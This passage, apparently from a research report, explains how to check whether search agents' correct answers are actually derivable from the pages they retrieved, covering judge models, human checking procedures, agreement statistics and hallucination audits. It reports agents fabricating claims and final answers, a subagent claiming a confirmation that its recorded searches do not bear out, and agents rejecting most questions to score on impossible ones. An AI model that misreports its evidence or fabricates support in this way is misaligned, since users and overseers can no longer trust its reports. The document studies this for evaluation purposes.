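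*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was about 92% accurate on short factual answers. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) compares an automated grader with two people on a random sample of about 100 answers. The grader agreed with one person 92.9% of the time and with the other 90.6%, while the two people agreed with each other 92.7% of the time. Some apparent judge errors are therefore answers that people also disagree about.

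The two kinds of error can differ greatly in frequency. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted but accepted only about 3% of those they had rejected. It was often too strict with answers that were correct but lacked detail. Yet even with a judge this strict, if the questions were so hard that only 15% of answers were right, about 18% of the accepted answers would be wrong at the same error rates.

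The closest evidence for search agents comes from Aji and colleagues, who collected 3,384 answers to hard questions in 13 languages. Each model judged its own answers, and together they accepted 723, or 21%. Three other judges then re-marked every answer and agreed with 98.8% to 99.3% of the original verdicts. Agreement this high is easier to reach when most answers are plainly wrong. One of the three, Kimi K2 Thinking, rejected 34 of the 723 accepted answers, nearly 5%. Nobody checked these 34 by hand, but even if Kimi's verdicts were all correct, the accepted set had a smaller share of wrong answers than the one in the invented example.

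That comparison would miss any error that the judges share. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tests two judges on riddles from different cultures. When the judges disagreed about an answer, people also disagreed with each other 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed, so it makes sense to send such cases to a person. But both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A tie-break would not catch these errors, because it is used only when the judges disagree. The rate is probably lower for closed-ended questions, since dates and names leave less room for interpretation than riddles do. Even so, a developer should have people check a sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

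A judge may also rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to mark answers strictly against the replacements. With randomly chosen replacements of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the new reference. Instructing GPT-4o more strongly to follow the reference reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1.

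GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in these tests. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may make worse judges, because GPT-5.2's performance on another task fell steeply when the supplied text contradicted what it had learned in training. The swapped references test judging more directly, and the newer model did better on them. On a real benchmark, a reference can contradict the judge's training if the answer has changed since then. Judges had less trouble with fast-changing facts and little-known people, so the problem may be smaller on benchmarks built from recent or obscure facts.

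### Correct recollections and discarded evidence

Even a perfect judge would pass every correct guess and recollection, including the Gemini-2.5-Pro answers on InfoDeepSeek that may not have needed a search.

The first stage also discards some trajectories in which the search succeeded. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "utilization failure" for a wrong answer given after the agent retrieved enough evidence to derive the right one. If a developer keeps only trajectories with matching answers, the data omits these failures and makes the agent look better at using evidence than it is.

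Some of the discarded trajectories could have been used for APTBench's answer-completion items. A base model needs only a question and retrieved text from which the reference answer follows, so the agent's wrong answer can be left out. Keeping only the trajectories that an agent answered correctly probably makes the test easier. To recover the usable ones, people would have to check the rejected trajectories too, which are the large majority on questions this hard.

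## Second stage: having people check whether the pages yield the answer

In the second stage, people decide whether each answer that matched the reference can be derived from the retrieved pages. Qin and colleagues describe this stage of APTBench's filter in a single sentence, so anyone repeating it has to take the details from elsewhere. The most useful details come from research on attribution, which studies whether a source supports a statement, and from a project that rechecked BrowseComp's questions.

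Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement s attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "according to P, s". The statement must make sense on its own, so the annotator first uses the question to expand a short answer. For example, "25 years old" might become "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Annotators apply the test strictly, so a page that says only that the New York subway opened in 1904 doesn't support "late 1904".

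An answer must pass this test to count as derivable from the pages, but a wrong answer such as "Abkhazian State University" can also pass, because Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether a response answered the question. Someone checking a search trajectory has to consider the whole question.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. It adds a fixed collection of documents to BrowseComp, which has questions and answers but no supporting pages. OpenAI's o3 model searched for pages to support each clue, and 14 university students checked what it found. The students marked the words that justified each clue, then decided whether the clues and passages together would let a person answer the whole question. If not, they spent at least 20 minutes looking for better pages before giving up. Of 1,005 questions, 830 passed.

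### How to check one trajectory

The procedure below adapts these methods to a search agent's record. The main difference is that the checker must not look for better pages, since the check is meant to find out what the agent's searches returned.

1. Write the question out as a list of steps, with the conditions that the answer and any intermediate names must meet. Do this before reading the trajectory. If a language model drafts the list, compare it with the question word by word, because a checker who works from the list won't notice a missing condition. The human check in *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, had this weakness: its two annotators judged claims that software had already separated, so they couldn't catch any claim that the software had dropped.
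2. For each step, find a passage in the retrieved text that supports it and copy the deciding words. Chen and colleagues required their students to mark the words because it encourages more careful checking than simply confirming a match. Most of the record will be irrelevant. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 web-agent trajectories held anything needed to trace or verify the answer.
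3. Check that the passages join up, meaning that they concern the same person, place or event. One page that Rashkin and colleagues discuss gives the new venue of an unnamed golf event, so a reader can't tell whether it is the tournament in the question.
4. List the other candidates that the retrieved text offers at each step, and test them against the same conditions.
5. Mark the answer, and note any doubt. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators could flag a judgement as uncertain, and they agreed less often on the claims they had flagged. These flags tell an adjudicator where to look first.

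The three marks need definitions that checkers can apply in the same way:

| Mark | What the retrieved text does |
|---|---|
| Derivable | It supports every step needed to single out the reference answer, and leaves no rival. |
| Partly derivable | It offers the reference answer as a candidate, but a needed step lacks support or a rival remains. |
| Not derivable | It gives a reader no reason to choose the reference answer. |

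A filter like APTBench's should keep only the derivable answers. The middle mark is still worth recording because it distinguishes an incomplete search from one that found nothing useful, but it is also the hardest to apply consistently. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgments of whether passages gave full, partial or no support to the sentences that cited them. Most of the disagreements involved partial support.

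The pages can support "every step needed" without supporting every clue. Chen and colleagues were stricter: if a question described a person by five characteristics, the documents had to confirm all five. That makes sense for a benchmark's document collection, which should contain a complete solution, but it is too strict for a trajectory. A trajectory's pages need to support only an identifying subset, meaning clues that together fit only the correct answer. When the clues are vague, a checker usually can't tell whether four out of five are enough. The answer should count as derivable only if the checker can explain why no one else fits the supported clues.

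### Marking the Abkhazia run

For the APTBench example, where the reference answer is Saratov State Agrarian University, a checker might fill in this record:

| Step | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2025 presidential election? | First search: the election commission approved the results, and Badra Gunba won with almost 55% of the vote. | Gunba |
| Where did Gunba study? | Second search: two results say that Gunba entered Abkhazian State University in 1998, and two say that Gunba graduated from the agrarian university in Saratov in 2003. | Two candidates |
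| Which of the two is an agrarian university? | The universities' names. | Saratov |

The passages can be linked because all four biographies in the second search name Badra Gunba and give the same birth date, 14 August 1981. They spell his birthplace in three ways (Sukhumi, Sokhumi and Sukhum), but all three refer to the same city.

The snippets name two universities but don't contradict each other. Gunba could have started at one in 1998 and finished at the other in 2003, and no snippet says that Gunba graduated from Abkhazian State University. The checker doesn't need to find out what happened in between, because the question asks only for an agrarian university. Of the two, only the Saratov university fits that description, as its name shows. The checker should therefore mark the answer derivable, even though the agent relied entirely on snippets.

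One snippet also mentions a thesis that Gunba defended in 2007, without clearly stating where. Nothing in the results suggests that Gunba attended a second agrarian university for this, though it is possible. A checker should count a rival answer only if the retrieved text gives some reason to consider it, since otherwise almost no answer would pass.

Another snippet gives the Saratov university's present name, Saratov State University of Genetics, Biotechnology and Engineering. An agent that answered with this name would be right, and the snippet would prove it, but a first-stage judge might well have rejected the answer because it didn't match the reference.

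Without the word "agrarian", the same snippets would support two answers to the question. In that case, the checker should mark the reference answer "partly derivable" and send the question back to its writers.

### The same answer without the evidence

Now suppose that the second search had returned only three results: the two biographies that mention Abkhazian State University and a news item about the election. The agent still answers "Saratov State Agrarian University", which matches the reference and so passes the first stage. But the retrieved text never mentions Saratov, and a reader who knew nothing about Gunba would have no reason to choose that answer. The answer is correct but not derivable, so the agent must have recalled or guessed it, unless the log is incomplete.

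The agent's answer is word for word the same in both versions. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) notes more generally that the same wording can be well grounded in one set of retrieved documents and unsupported by another. A checker therefore can't reuse a mark from one run for another, even when the question and answer are identical.

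If the agent writes "I have confirmed that Gunba studied in Saratov" before it answers, the mark should not change, because the agent's own statements are not retrieved evidence. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which a subagent reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched a condition about seven talks, although the visible record contained no searches by that subagent. The main agent accepted the claim and added further details as though it had confirmed them independently. The record didn't show whether Peri was the right person.

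The answer would be partly derivable if the Saratov snippets remained and every passage saying who won the election were deleted instead. A reader would learn that Gunba was nominated for president and had studied at an agrarian university, which makes Saratov a plausible answer, but couldn't tell whether Gunba had won.

### Snippets, opened pages and changed pages

People disagree about whether a search snippet is enough to support an answer. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes a case in which a human annotator and a GPT model accepted an answer based on search results, while two other judge models, Qwen and Gemini, required the agent to have opened the city's alerts page. Both positions are reasonable. Opening the page is good practice for an agent, because a snippet can leave out a qualification or run together sentences from different parts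 of the page. But whether an answer is derivable depends only on the text the agent received, which includes the snippet. A checker should therefore accept snippets and record which answers depend on them alone, so that a stricter reader can recount without those answers.

Checkers can make the opposite mistake with opened pages, because the agent may have received only part of the text. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues gave agents only the first 512 tokens of each document (a token is a word or part of a word). For 86.5% of the questions, at least one document containing the answer had it within those 512 tokens. For the remaining 13.5%, a checker reading the full documents could find an answer that was missing from the excerpts available to the agent.

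A checker can also be given too little text, so it needs the same text as the agent. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automatic scorer marked 14 claims unsupported that two people both considered supported. All 14 had passages longer than the scorer's cut-off, and in 13 cases some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the first 1,500 characters.

If a page has changed since the run, the checker should use the saved copy, because it excludes facts added later and keeps evidence that has since been deleted. Zhang and colleagues point out that a link often loses the filters and sorting that an agent applied, so a person who follows it sees a different list. If the log contains only addresses, an archived copy from about the same date may be an acceptable substitute, but the checker should note the substitution. If no copy exists, the mark should be "cannot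 check", kept separate from "not derivable" because the log is incomplete, which doesn't show that the agent's search failed.

### What the checker may add

Every reader relies on some knowledge from outside the retrieved text. Even in the Abkhazia run, the checker has to know that Sukhum and Sukhumi are the same city. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a page that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can conclude from this that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only by knowing that these films make up the trilogy and assuming that all the times are for the cinema versions.

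A workable rule is to let the checker use ordinary language, arithmetic and general knowledge that most adults share, but no specialist facts about the subject of the question. The checker should write down any outside knowledge they use. If the answer depends on an outside fact that only someone familiar with the subject would know, it is partly derivable at best. Rashkin and colleagues instead told annotators to flag a source that they couldn't judge without expert knowledge, which removed it from that annotator's queue. It is better to pass a trajectory that needs expert knowledge to a specialist, since dropping such trajectories would leave an easier set than the original.

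Familiarity with a subject can also make checkers worse. Thakur and colleagues found that people sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all, and suspected that they were relying on memory. One such sentence was about when Taylor Swift began dating Harry Styles, and anyone who already knew the story could easily make that mistake. Someone who has never heard of the subject may be better at a derivability check, because they can't unknowingly fill gaps from memory.

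An answer that requires calculation counts as derivable if the retrieved text supplies all the inputs. Chen and colleagues accepted a researcher's list of publications as evidence for the answer "7", although the number might not appear on the page. The checker has to write out the count or sum and confirm that the inputs are precise enough. For example, George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968, so he was 25 when it came out. If the page gave only the two years, he could have been 24 or 25, so the answer would be only partly derivable.

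The person checking a translated page should read the original language, or at least have the original text beside the translation. For example, the evidence for the second degree in InfoDeepSeek's question about Guatemala's president is in Spanish. Machine translation is good enough to find the relevant passage in a long page, but it is less reliable for the words that decide the answer, because it may give two institutions the same English name or one institution two names. If the agent received a translation, the checker should judge that version and note any errors in it.

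### When sources conflict

Researchers have dealt with conflicting sources in different ways. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to judge only whether a statement represented its source accurately, not whether the source was trustworthy. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had specialists check claims in long research reports against the wider literature, and counted a claim as supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicted it.

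Neither rule quite suits a derivability check. The first would let a checker accept the reference answer whenever one page states it, even if five others disagree. The second encourages the checker to bring in outside opinions about which source is right. The retrieved text should give the reader a reason to prefer one answer, such as a condition in the question (as with "agrarian"), a later date, or a page that explains the other page's mistake.

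Suppose one result said Gunba graduated from the agrarian university in Saratov in 2003, and another named an agrarian university in a different city for the same degree and year. The word "agrarian" would no longer help to choose between them. If nothing else in the results favoured Saratov, the answer would be only partly derivable, although it matches the reference.

Counting pages is a poor way to settle such a conflict, because websites copy from one another. In the real run, both snippets that mention Abkhazian State University come from the same outlet, Pravda Abkhazia.

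### Whether to show the checker the reference answer

Qin and colleagues' evaluators checked whether the correct answer could be derived from the pages, which suggests that they knew the answer. Knowing it makes checking quicker, because a checker can search the record for "Saratov" and read the surrounding text. But a checker who knows the answer may accept a weak passage as sufficient or miss a rival answer.

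Thakur and colleagues provide some evidence that seeing a verdict first influences people's judgments. Human judges' labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see GPT-4o's label. The two conditions covered different topics, 22 in the first and 14 in the second, so easier material may explain some of the increase. These judges saw a suggested label rather than a reference answer, but a reference answer would probably influence a checker in a similar way.

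Other studies have kept such information from their annotators. Deng and colleagues shuffled the trajectories and did not tell annotators how an automatic indicator had classified each trajectory. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, the annotators did not know that the study compared two systems. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), annotators first judged each run without seeing the automatic verdict, then saw it and said whether they agreed.

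The same order works well here. The checker first reads the question and the retrieved text, then writes down the best-supported answer. The agent's reasoning, queries and final response stay hidden, because a query such as "Badra Gunba Saratov agrarian university" would give the answer away. The checker then sees the reference answer and completes the five steps. If the checker had already reached the reference answer unaided, that is strong evidence that it can be derived from the text. If not, the second look shows whether the evidence was missing or the checker overlooked it.

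Reading blind takes longer, especially when a trajectory has hundreds of steps. If this takes too long to do for every trajectory, a developer could have only one of two checkers read blind, or use blind reading only for a sample of trajectories.

### How well checkers agree

In describing the filter, Qin and colleagues don't report how many people checked the APTBench trajectories, how often they agreed or how many trajectories they removed. We can't work out the last figure from the 350 answer-completion items, because the model comparison and the later shortening of answers also removed some. We therefore can't tell how often the agents gave correct answers that their searches didn't support, which would have been one of the most interesting results.

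Other studies give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. Most report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most answers fall into one category. If two checkers each mark 85% of answers derivable and the rest not derivable, they would agree on 74.5% of answers by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.61. If each marked half the answers derivable, the same 90% would give 0.80. A developer should report both the raw agreement and kappa.

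The table includes two further studies of research agents, *DEER* (2025) and *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026).

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether one document supports a conversational answer | 88% to 89% of pairs |
| *DEER* | Whether a cited source supports a claim | Kappa 0.80 |
| *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* | Whether claims have support, on 100 claims | 94%, kappa 0.81 |
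| *GANDR* | Support for 148 legal assertions, with four possible labels | 88.5%, kappa 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which steps of a trajectory hold evidence | Kappa 0.80 |
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | Individual actions and claims in 20 long trajectories | Kappa 0.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | Evidence for BrowseComp questions | Over 80% |

The last row is the closest to a derivability check and has the lowest percentage. This is expected, because a checker who has to combine several passages has more chances to make a mistake than one who compares a claim with a single source.

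Two people can also agree and both be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with two experts on 50 conversational answers. Individual annotators matched the experts' consensus 78% of the time, much less often than they matched one another. Many of the differences involved names. Annotators tended to accept cases that the experts did not, such as a page about "mayer" used to support an answer about the musician John Mayer.

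Huang and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by hiding claims with known answers among the real ones. Their annotators were doctoral students working on reports in their own specialities, yet they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four out of five of these claims contained a planted error, so the annotators must have misjudged between 24% and 49% of the false claims, depending on how many of the true ones they got right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over several rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and reasons of increasingly capable AI agents. Some of that gain may have come from the extra time they spent on the same claims.

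Checking a trajectory should be easier than this, because the checker only has to read what the agent retrieved, whereas these specialists had to search the literature. But some causes of error are the same. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that attention faded over long sessions. Thakur and colleagues found that people missed sentences in the middle or at the end of passages of only 500 to 1,000 characters.

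Training improves annotators' judgements. Rashkin and colleagues began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items in which annotators had to write out their reasons, and used those reasons to correct the instructions. In an internal audit of a small sample of judgements on news summaries, 67% were acceptable in the first batch and 100% from the fourth batch onward.

### How many trajectories to check

The time a check takes depends mostly on the length of the record. With practice, Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took an average of 73 seconds to compare a conversational answer with one document. Zhang and colleagues' two researchers spent about 20 hours on 96 trajectories with an average of 12 steps. If that total covers both people, each took about six minutes per trajectory. Chen and colleagues' students needed more than 400 hours for 1,005 questions, or about 24 minutes per question, including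 the search for missing pages. The annotators for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* took 75 to 150 minutes per trajectory because they judged every action and claim in it, about 440 in total.

A developer building a filtered set, as Qin and colleagues were, needs someone to check every trajectory, because checking only a sample wouldn't identify which of the others to remove. A second person should then recheck a random sample of the accepted trajectories. If they find no mistakes in 150, the error rate among the accepted trajectories is probably below 2%, at 95% confidence.

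A random sample of about 200 correct answers is a sensible starting point if the aim is only to estimate how many of an agent's correct answers are derivable. Two people should mark each trajectory independently. When they differ, a third person should read both sets of copied passages and decide, without knowing who copied which. Some teams settle differences by discussion instead, but Huang and colleagues found in their pilot that a less confident annotator often deferred to the other, which raises agreement without improving accuracy. Either way, teams should publish the level of agreement from before the differences were settled.

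Suppose that an agent answered 1,000 questions correctly, and that after adjudication 170 of the 200 sampled answers are derivable. The estimate is 85%. A 95% confidence interval, using Wilson's formula, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p = 0.85, n = 200 and z = 1.96. This gives a range from 79.4% to 89.3%. Somewhere between 107 and 206 of the 1,000 correct answers therefore lack adequate support in the retrieved text. The true uncertainty is slightly smaller, because the sample covers a fifth of the whole set, but the formula also assumes that the adjudicated marks are right.

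| Trajectories sampled | 95% interval around 85% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76.7% to 90.7% |
| 200 | 79.4% to 89.3% |
| 400 | 81.2% to 88.2% |

Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 narrows the interval by only about three points. At six to 24 minutes per mark, double-marking the extra 200 trajectories would take roughly 40 to 160 hours. Some of that time would be better spent measuring how accurate the checkers are.

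The developer can do this with little extra work by altering trajectories, as in the Abkhazia run. The developer takes about 20 that are clearly derivable, deletes the passages that yield the answer, and mixes the altered trajectories in with the others without telling the checkers. Anyone who marks one of these derivable has read carelessly or used outside knowledge. Twenty will reveal only serious problems, since a checker who wrongly accepts 10% of such cases has a 12% chance of accepting none of them. The developer must exclude the altered trajectories from the estimate.

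Comparing two agents takes larger samples. If a developer samples 200 correct answers from each agent and finds that 85% of one agent's and 80% of the other's are derivable from the retrieved pages, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the developer can't say which agent relied more on what it had retrieved.

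## Using models to check support, and what they show about hallucination

Checking one trajectory by hand takes from a few minutes to more than two hours, so a developer with thousands of them will want a model to do some of the work. A judge model can decide whether the retrieved text supports each step of the answer. Alternatively, a model can try to answer the question again using only the evidence the agent selected.

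### Asking a judge about each step

*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the first method to short-answer questions. A model splits the question into sub-questions, one for each requirement the answer must meet. It then marks each sub-question "supported", "not found" or "contradicted" for a proposed answer. The answer's score is the share of sub-questions marked "supported".

The researchers designed this method to choose among several answers from the same agent, and its verifier runs its own searches. To check whether an answer can be derived from what the agent retrieved, a developer would have to limit the verifier to the text in the trajectory, just as a human checker must not look for better pages.

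The results show that missing evidence shouldn't count in an answer's favour. On 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5-mini scored 60.5% when only "supported" earned a point, but 50.5% when "not found" earned one too. The method also uncovered errors in 10 of the 200 questions. In some, the reference answer failed one of the requirements, and in others, more than one answer met them all.

A long trajectory holds more text than a judge can read reliably for every claim. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* describes a cheaper pipeline:

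1. Software cuts the retrieved documents into chunks of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant to the claim.
2. A small model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, compares the claim with these chunks. If it is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports the claim, the claim passes.
3. DeepSeek-V3.2 decides the remaining cases.

In a trial, the small model settled about 40% of the claims by itself. The whole pipeline was 95.2% accurate on a standard set of claims about Wikipedia and 87.3% accurate on a set of scientific claims. Search agents did not write the claims in either set.

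A claim passes only if a single document supports it, so a claim fails when its evidence is spread over several pages. In the Abkhazia run, no single snippet shows that the winner of the 2025 election attended an agrarian university. The judge has to check the election result and the degree as separate claims, and a check outside the judge has to confirm that both concern the same Gunba.

### Answering again from the evidence

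InfoDeepSeek uses the second method. When an agent finishes searching, it selects up to five pieces of evidence and ranks them by importance. The model then answers the question from the first piece alone, from the first two, and so on. Xi and colleagues call the result information accuracy, or IA@k:

IA@k = questions answered correctly from the top k pieces / all questions.

They also have the model answer from everything it retrieved, and use that accuracy to calculate "effective evidence utilization":

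utilisation = highest IA@k for any k from 1 to 5 / accuracy from everything retrieved.

A ratio well below 1 suggests that the agent found useful evidence but did not select it. The table gives four of the published results.

| Model | Accuracy from everything retrieved | IA@1 | IA@5 | Highest IA@k | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 22.45% | 18.78% | 21.63% | 21.63% | 0.964 |
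| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.10% | 13.47% | 16.73% | 17.96% | 1.189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.98% | 5.71% | 10.20% | 10.20% | 1.136 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 10.61% | 6.12% | 8.16% | 8.16% | 0.769 |

DeepSeek-R1's ratio is above 1 because it answered 44 of the 245 questions correctly from its three best pieces of evidence, but only 37 from everything it retrieved. Selecting the evidence may have removed distracting text. The software also limited the models to 4,096 tokens and cut earlier material when a record was longer, so "everything retrieved" may often have been incomplete. Taking the highest of five scores also raises the ratio slightly by chance.

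The ratio is also a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. When DeepSeek-V3 used Google instead of DuckDuckGo, its accuracy when answering from everything retrieved rose from 8.98% to 28.57%, but its utilisation fell from 1.136 to 0.857.

The more serious flaw is that the model may already know the answer. In the altered Abkhazia run, none of the results mentions Saratov, but a model that remembers where Gunba studied could still answer "Saratov", and IA@k would count the evidence as sufficient. Gemini-2.5-Pro apparently knew the answers to 58 of InfoDeepSeek's questions without searching, more than the 53 it answered correctly from its five pieces of evidence. Many of the 53 may not be among the 58, but we can't tell from the score.

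One remedy is to have a model that knows less read the evidence. Xi and colleagues did something close to this when they had DeepSeek-V3 answer from the evidence that each of seven models had selected. They report that scores were generally slightly lower than when each model read its own evidence, but at IA@5 three scores rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell from 29.52% to 27.62%. The percentages suggest that this comparison covered only 105 questions, which would make the drop two questions. Such a small drop is mildly reassuring, because DeepSeek-V3 seems to know far fewer of the answers than Gemini-2.5-Pro.

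InfoDeepSeek's agents summarise the documents they select, and a summary may include a fact that came from the agent's own knowledge and isn't in the document. Using a weaker reader doesn't solve this problem, so the reader should get the original text.

For questions about recent events, a developer can use a reader model whose training ended before the event. For other questions, the developer can first test the reader without any text, then ignore its results with the text on any question it answered correctly. The reader still needs to be good at combining passages, or it will reject evidence that a person would find sufficient.

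Another safeguard is to require the reader to quote a passage for each step and have software confirm that the passage appears word for word in the log. This catches invented evidence, but a model that has memorized the answer can still quote a passage that only mentions the right person. A second model or a person therefore has to judge whether the quotations prove the answer.

### How well judges agree with people

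In the TREC comparison by Thakur and colleagues, the 56% agreement between GPT-4o and people working from scratch corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, marking 18% of the 6,742 sentence–passage pairs "no support", while people marked 35%.

A filter that requires full support needs a judge that can tell full support from anything less. The same figures imply that GPT-4o and the human judges agreed on this distinction for about 74% of the pairs. The human judges gave the same label to about two-thirds of the pairs that GPT-4o marked "full support".

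Some of the disagreement came from human mistakes. Another person re-marked 537 of the disputed pairs without relying on either label, and matched GPT-4o about half the time and the first human judge about a third of the time. GPT-4o made mistakes too, such as equating police with security specialists or overlooking unsupported details at the end of a sentence. It also tended to give partial credit to passages that were on topic but supported nothing in the sentence.

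Newer studies report moderate to high agreement. At the low end, 15 researchers in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) checked 80 claims from long research reports and agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Agreement rose to 75% without the claims from one system, many of which were hard to interpret.

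*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority view of three people on five classification tasks. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) is the closest match to a trajectory check. It labels the individual steps of search agents, including whether their reasoning is based on the evidence. Kappa was above 0.7 between model judges and experts and above 0.8 between people.

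Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. A developer can't assume that a new judge errs in the same direction as the last one.

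### How DeepHalluBench scores a trajectory

Researchers have also used judge models to audit whole trajectories and find where unsupported claims come from. The most detailed audit is DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that first appeared in January 2026 with the paper *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. It tests deep-research agents (search agents built to write long reports), although half of its questions are closed-ended.

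The benchmark treats a trajectory as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarising. A model breaks each plan into single actions, each summary into single claims and the user's question into separate requirements. The current version of the paper sorts failures into four types, whose initials spell PING:

- **Propagation** is an action based on an earlier hallucinated claim. The score is the share of all actions that have this fault.
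- **Intent** covers two planning failures. The agent may take an action that departs from the question, including a badly worded search, or it may never address one of the requirements. The benchmark measures the first as a share of actions and the second as a share of requirements.
- **Noise-induced** hallucination means that the agent retrieved relevant evidence and neglected it, even if it made no false claim as a result.
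- **Grounding** concerns the summaries. A claim is a fabrication if nothing in the recorded evidence supports it, and a misattribution if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does.

The benchmark scores the agent's queries under "intent" and its use of the results under "noise". It doesn't score the search engine, because the model can't control it.

To measure noise, software groups similar chunks of retrieved text into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. Each cluster that the agent ignored adds a penalty:

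penalty = size of the cluster × number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used / rank of the cluster.

The noise score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. The penalty is largest when the agent ignores a large, highly relevant cluster while using many less relevant ones. A score of 0.3 means that the total penalty was 30% of the estimated worst case, not that the agent ignored 30% of the evidence.

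Two annotators audited the evaluator on 20 trajectories, and the team revised its prompts after each round. The share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 46% and then to about 4%. The rate would probably be higher on new trajectories, since the team had used these same 20 to improve the evaluator.

### What the audit found

The researchers chose the questions because they provoked hallucination. They ran two open-source agents on 322 candidate questions from three existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp, and kept the 25 questions from each benchmark with the highest average hallucination scores. They added 25 impossible questions, each made by changing a detail of an answerable question so that no answer met all the conditions.

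The resulting rates are much higher than they would be for typical questions. Choosing questions by the evaluator's own score may also have favoured those on which it raises false alarms.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Off-course actions | Neglected requirements | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
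| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Grok's interface did not show its plans, so the researchers couldn't score them. The other agents' plans were mostly on topic but often missed some of what the user had asked for.

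Someone who reads the whole trajectory could still derive a misattributed claim, because its support is somewhere in the record, but could not derive a fabricated one. Salesforce's agent has the highest combined rate of fabrication and misattribution, at 32%, but two-thirds of its errors are misattributions. OpenAI's combined rate is 22%, but a larger share of its claims had no support anywhere.

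On the closed-ended questions, a high score for rejecting impossible questions may only mean that the agent often gives up. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of the impossible questions and Qwen's rejected 72%, but neither answered any of the 25 answerable ones. Gemini's agent answered 12% of the answerable questions and rejected none of the impossible ones. OpenAI's scored 28% on both.

The researchers traced wrong outcomes on these questions to the earliest decisive error, which was often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. In other runs, the commercial agents fabricated a final answer even though the evaluator found no error in any recorded step. A checker who reads only the intermediate steps would miss those fabrications.

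The audit also found that agents tend to overlook evidence that appears only once. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. The researchers call this a "homogeneity bias", but their counting method may explain part of the difference. They count a cluster as used if the agent used any chunk in it, so a large cluster has more chances to count.

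The evaluator is lenient by design. Its judge is instructed to accept ambiguous claims, and an intermediate claim needs no source if it is common knowledge. These rules are reasonable for finding harmful hallucinations, but in a derivability check they would pass some facts that the model recalled from training instead of taking from the retrieved pages.

### Statements that an agent's own sources don't support

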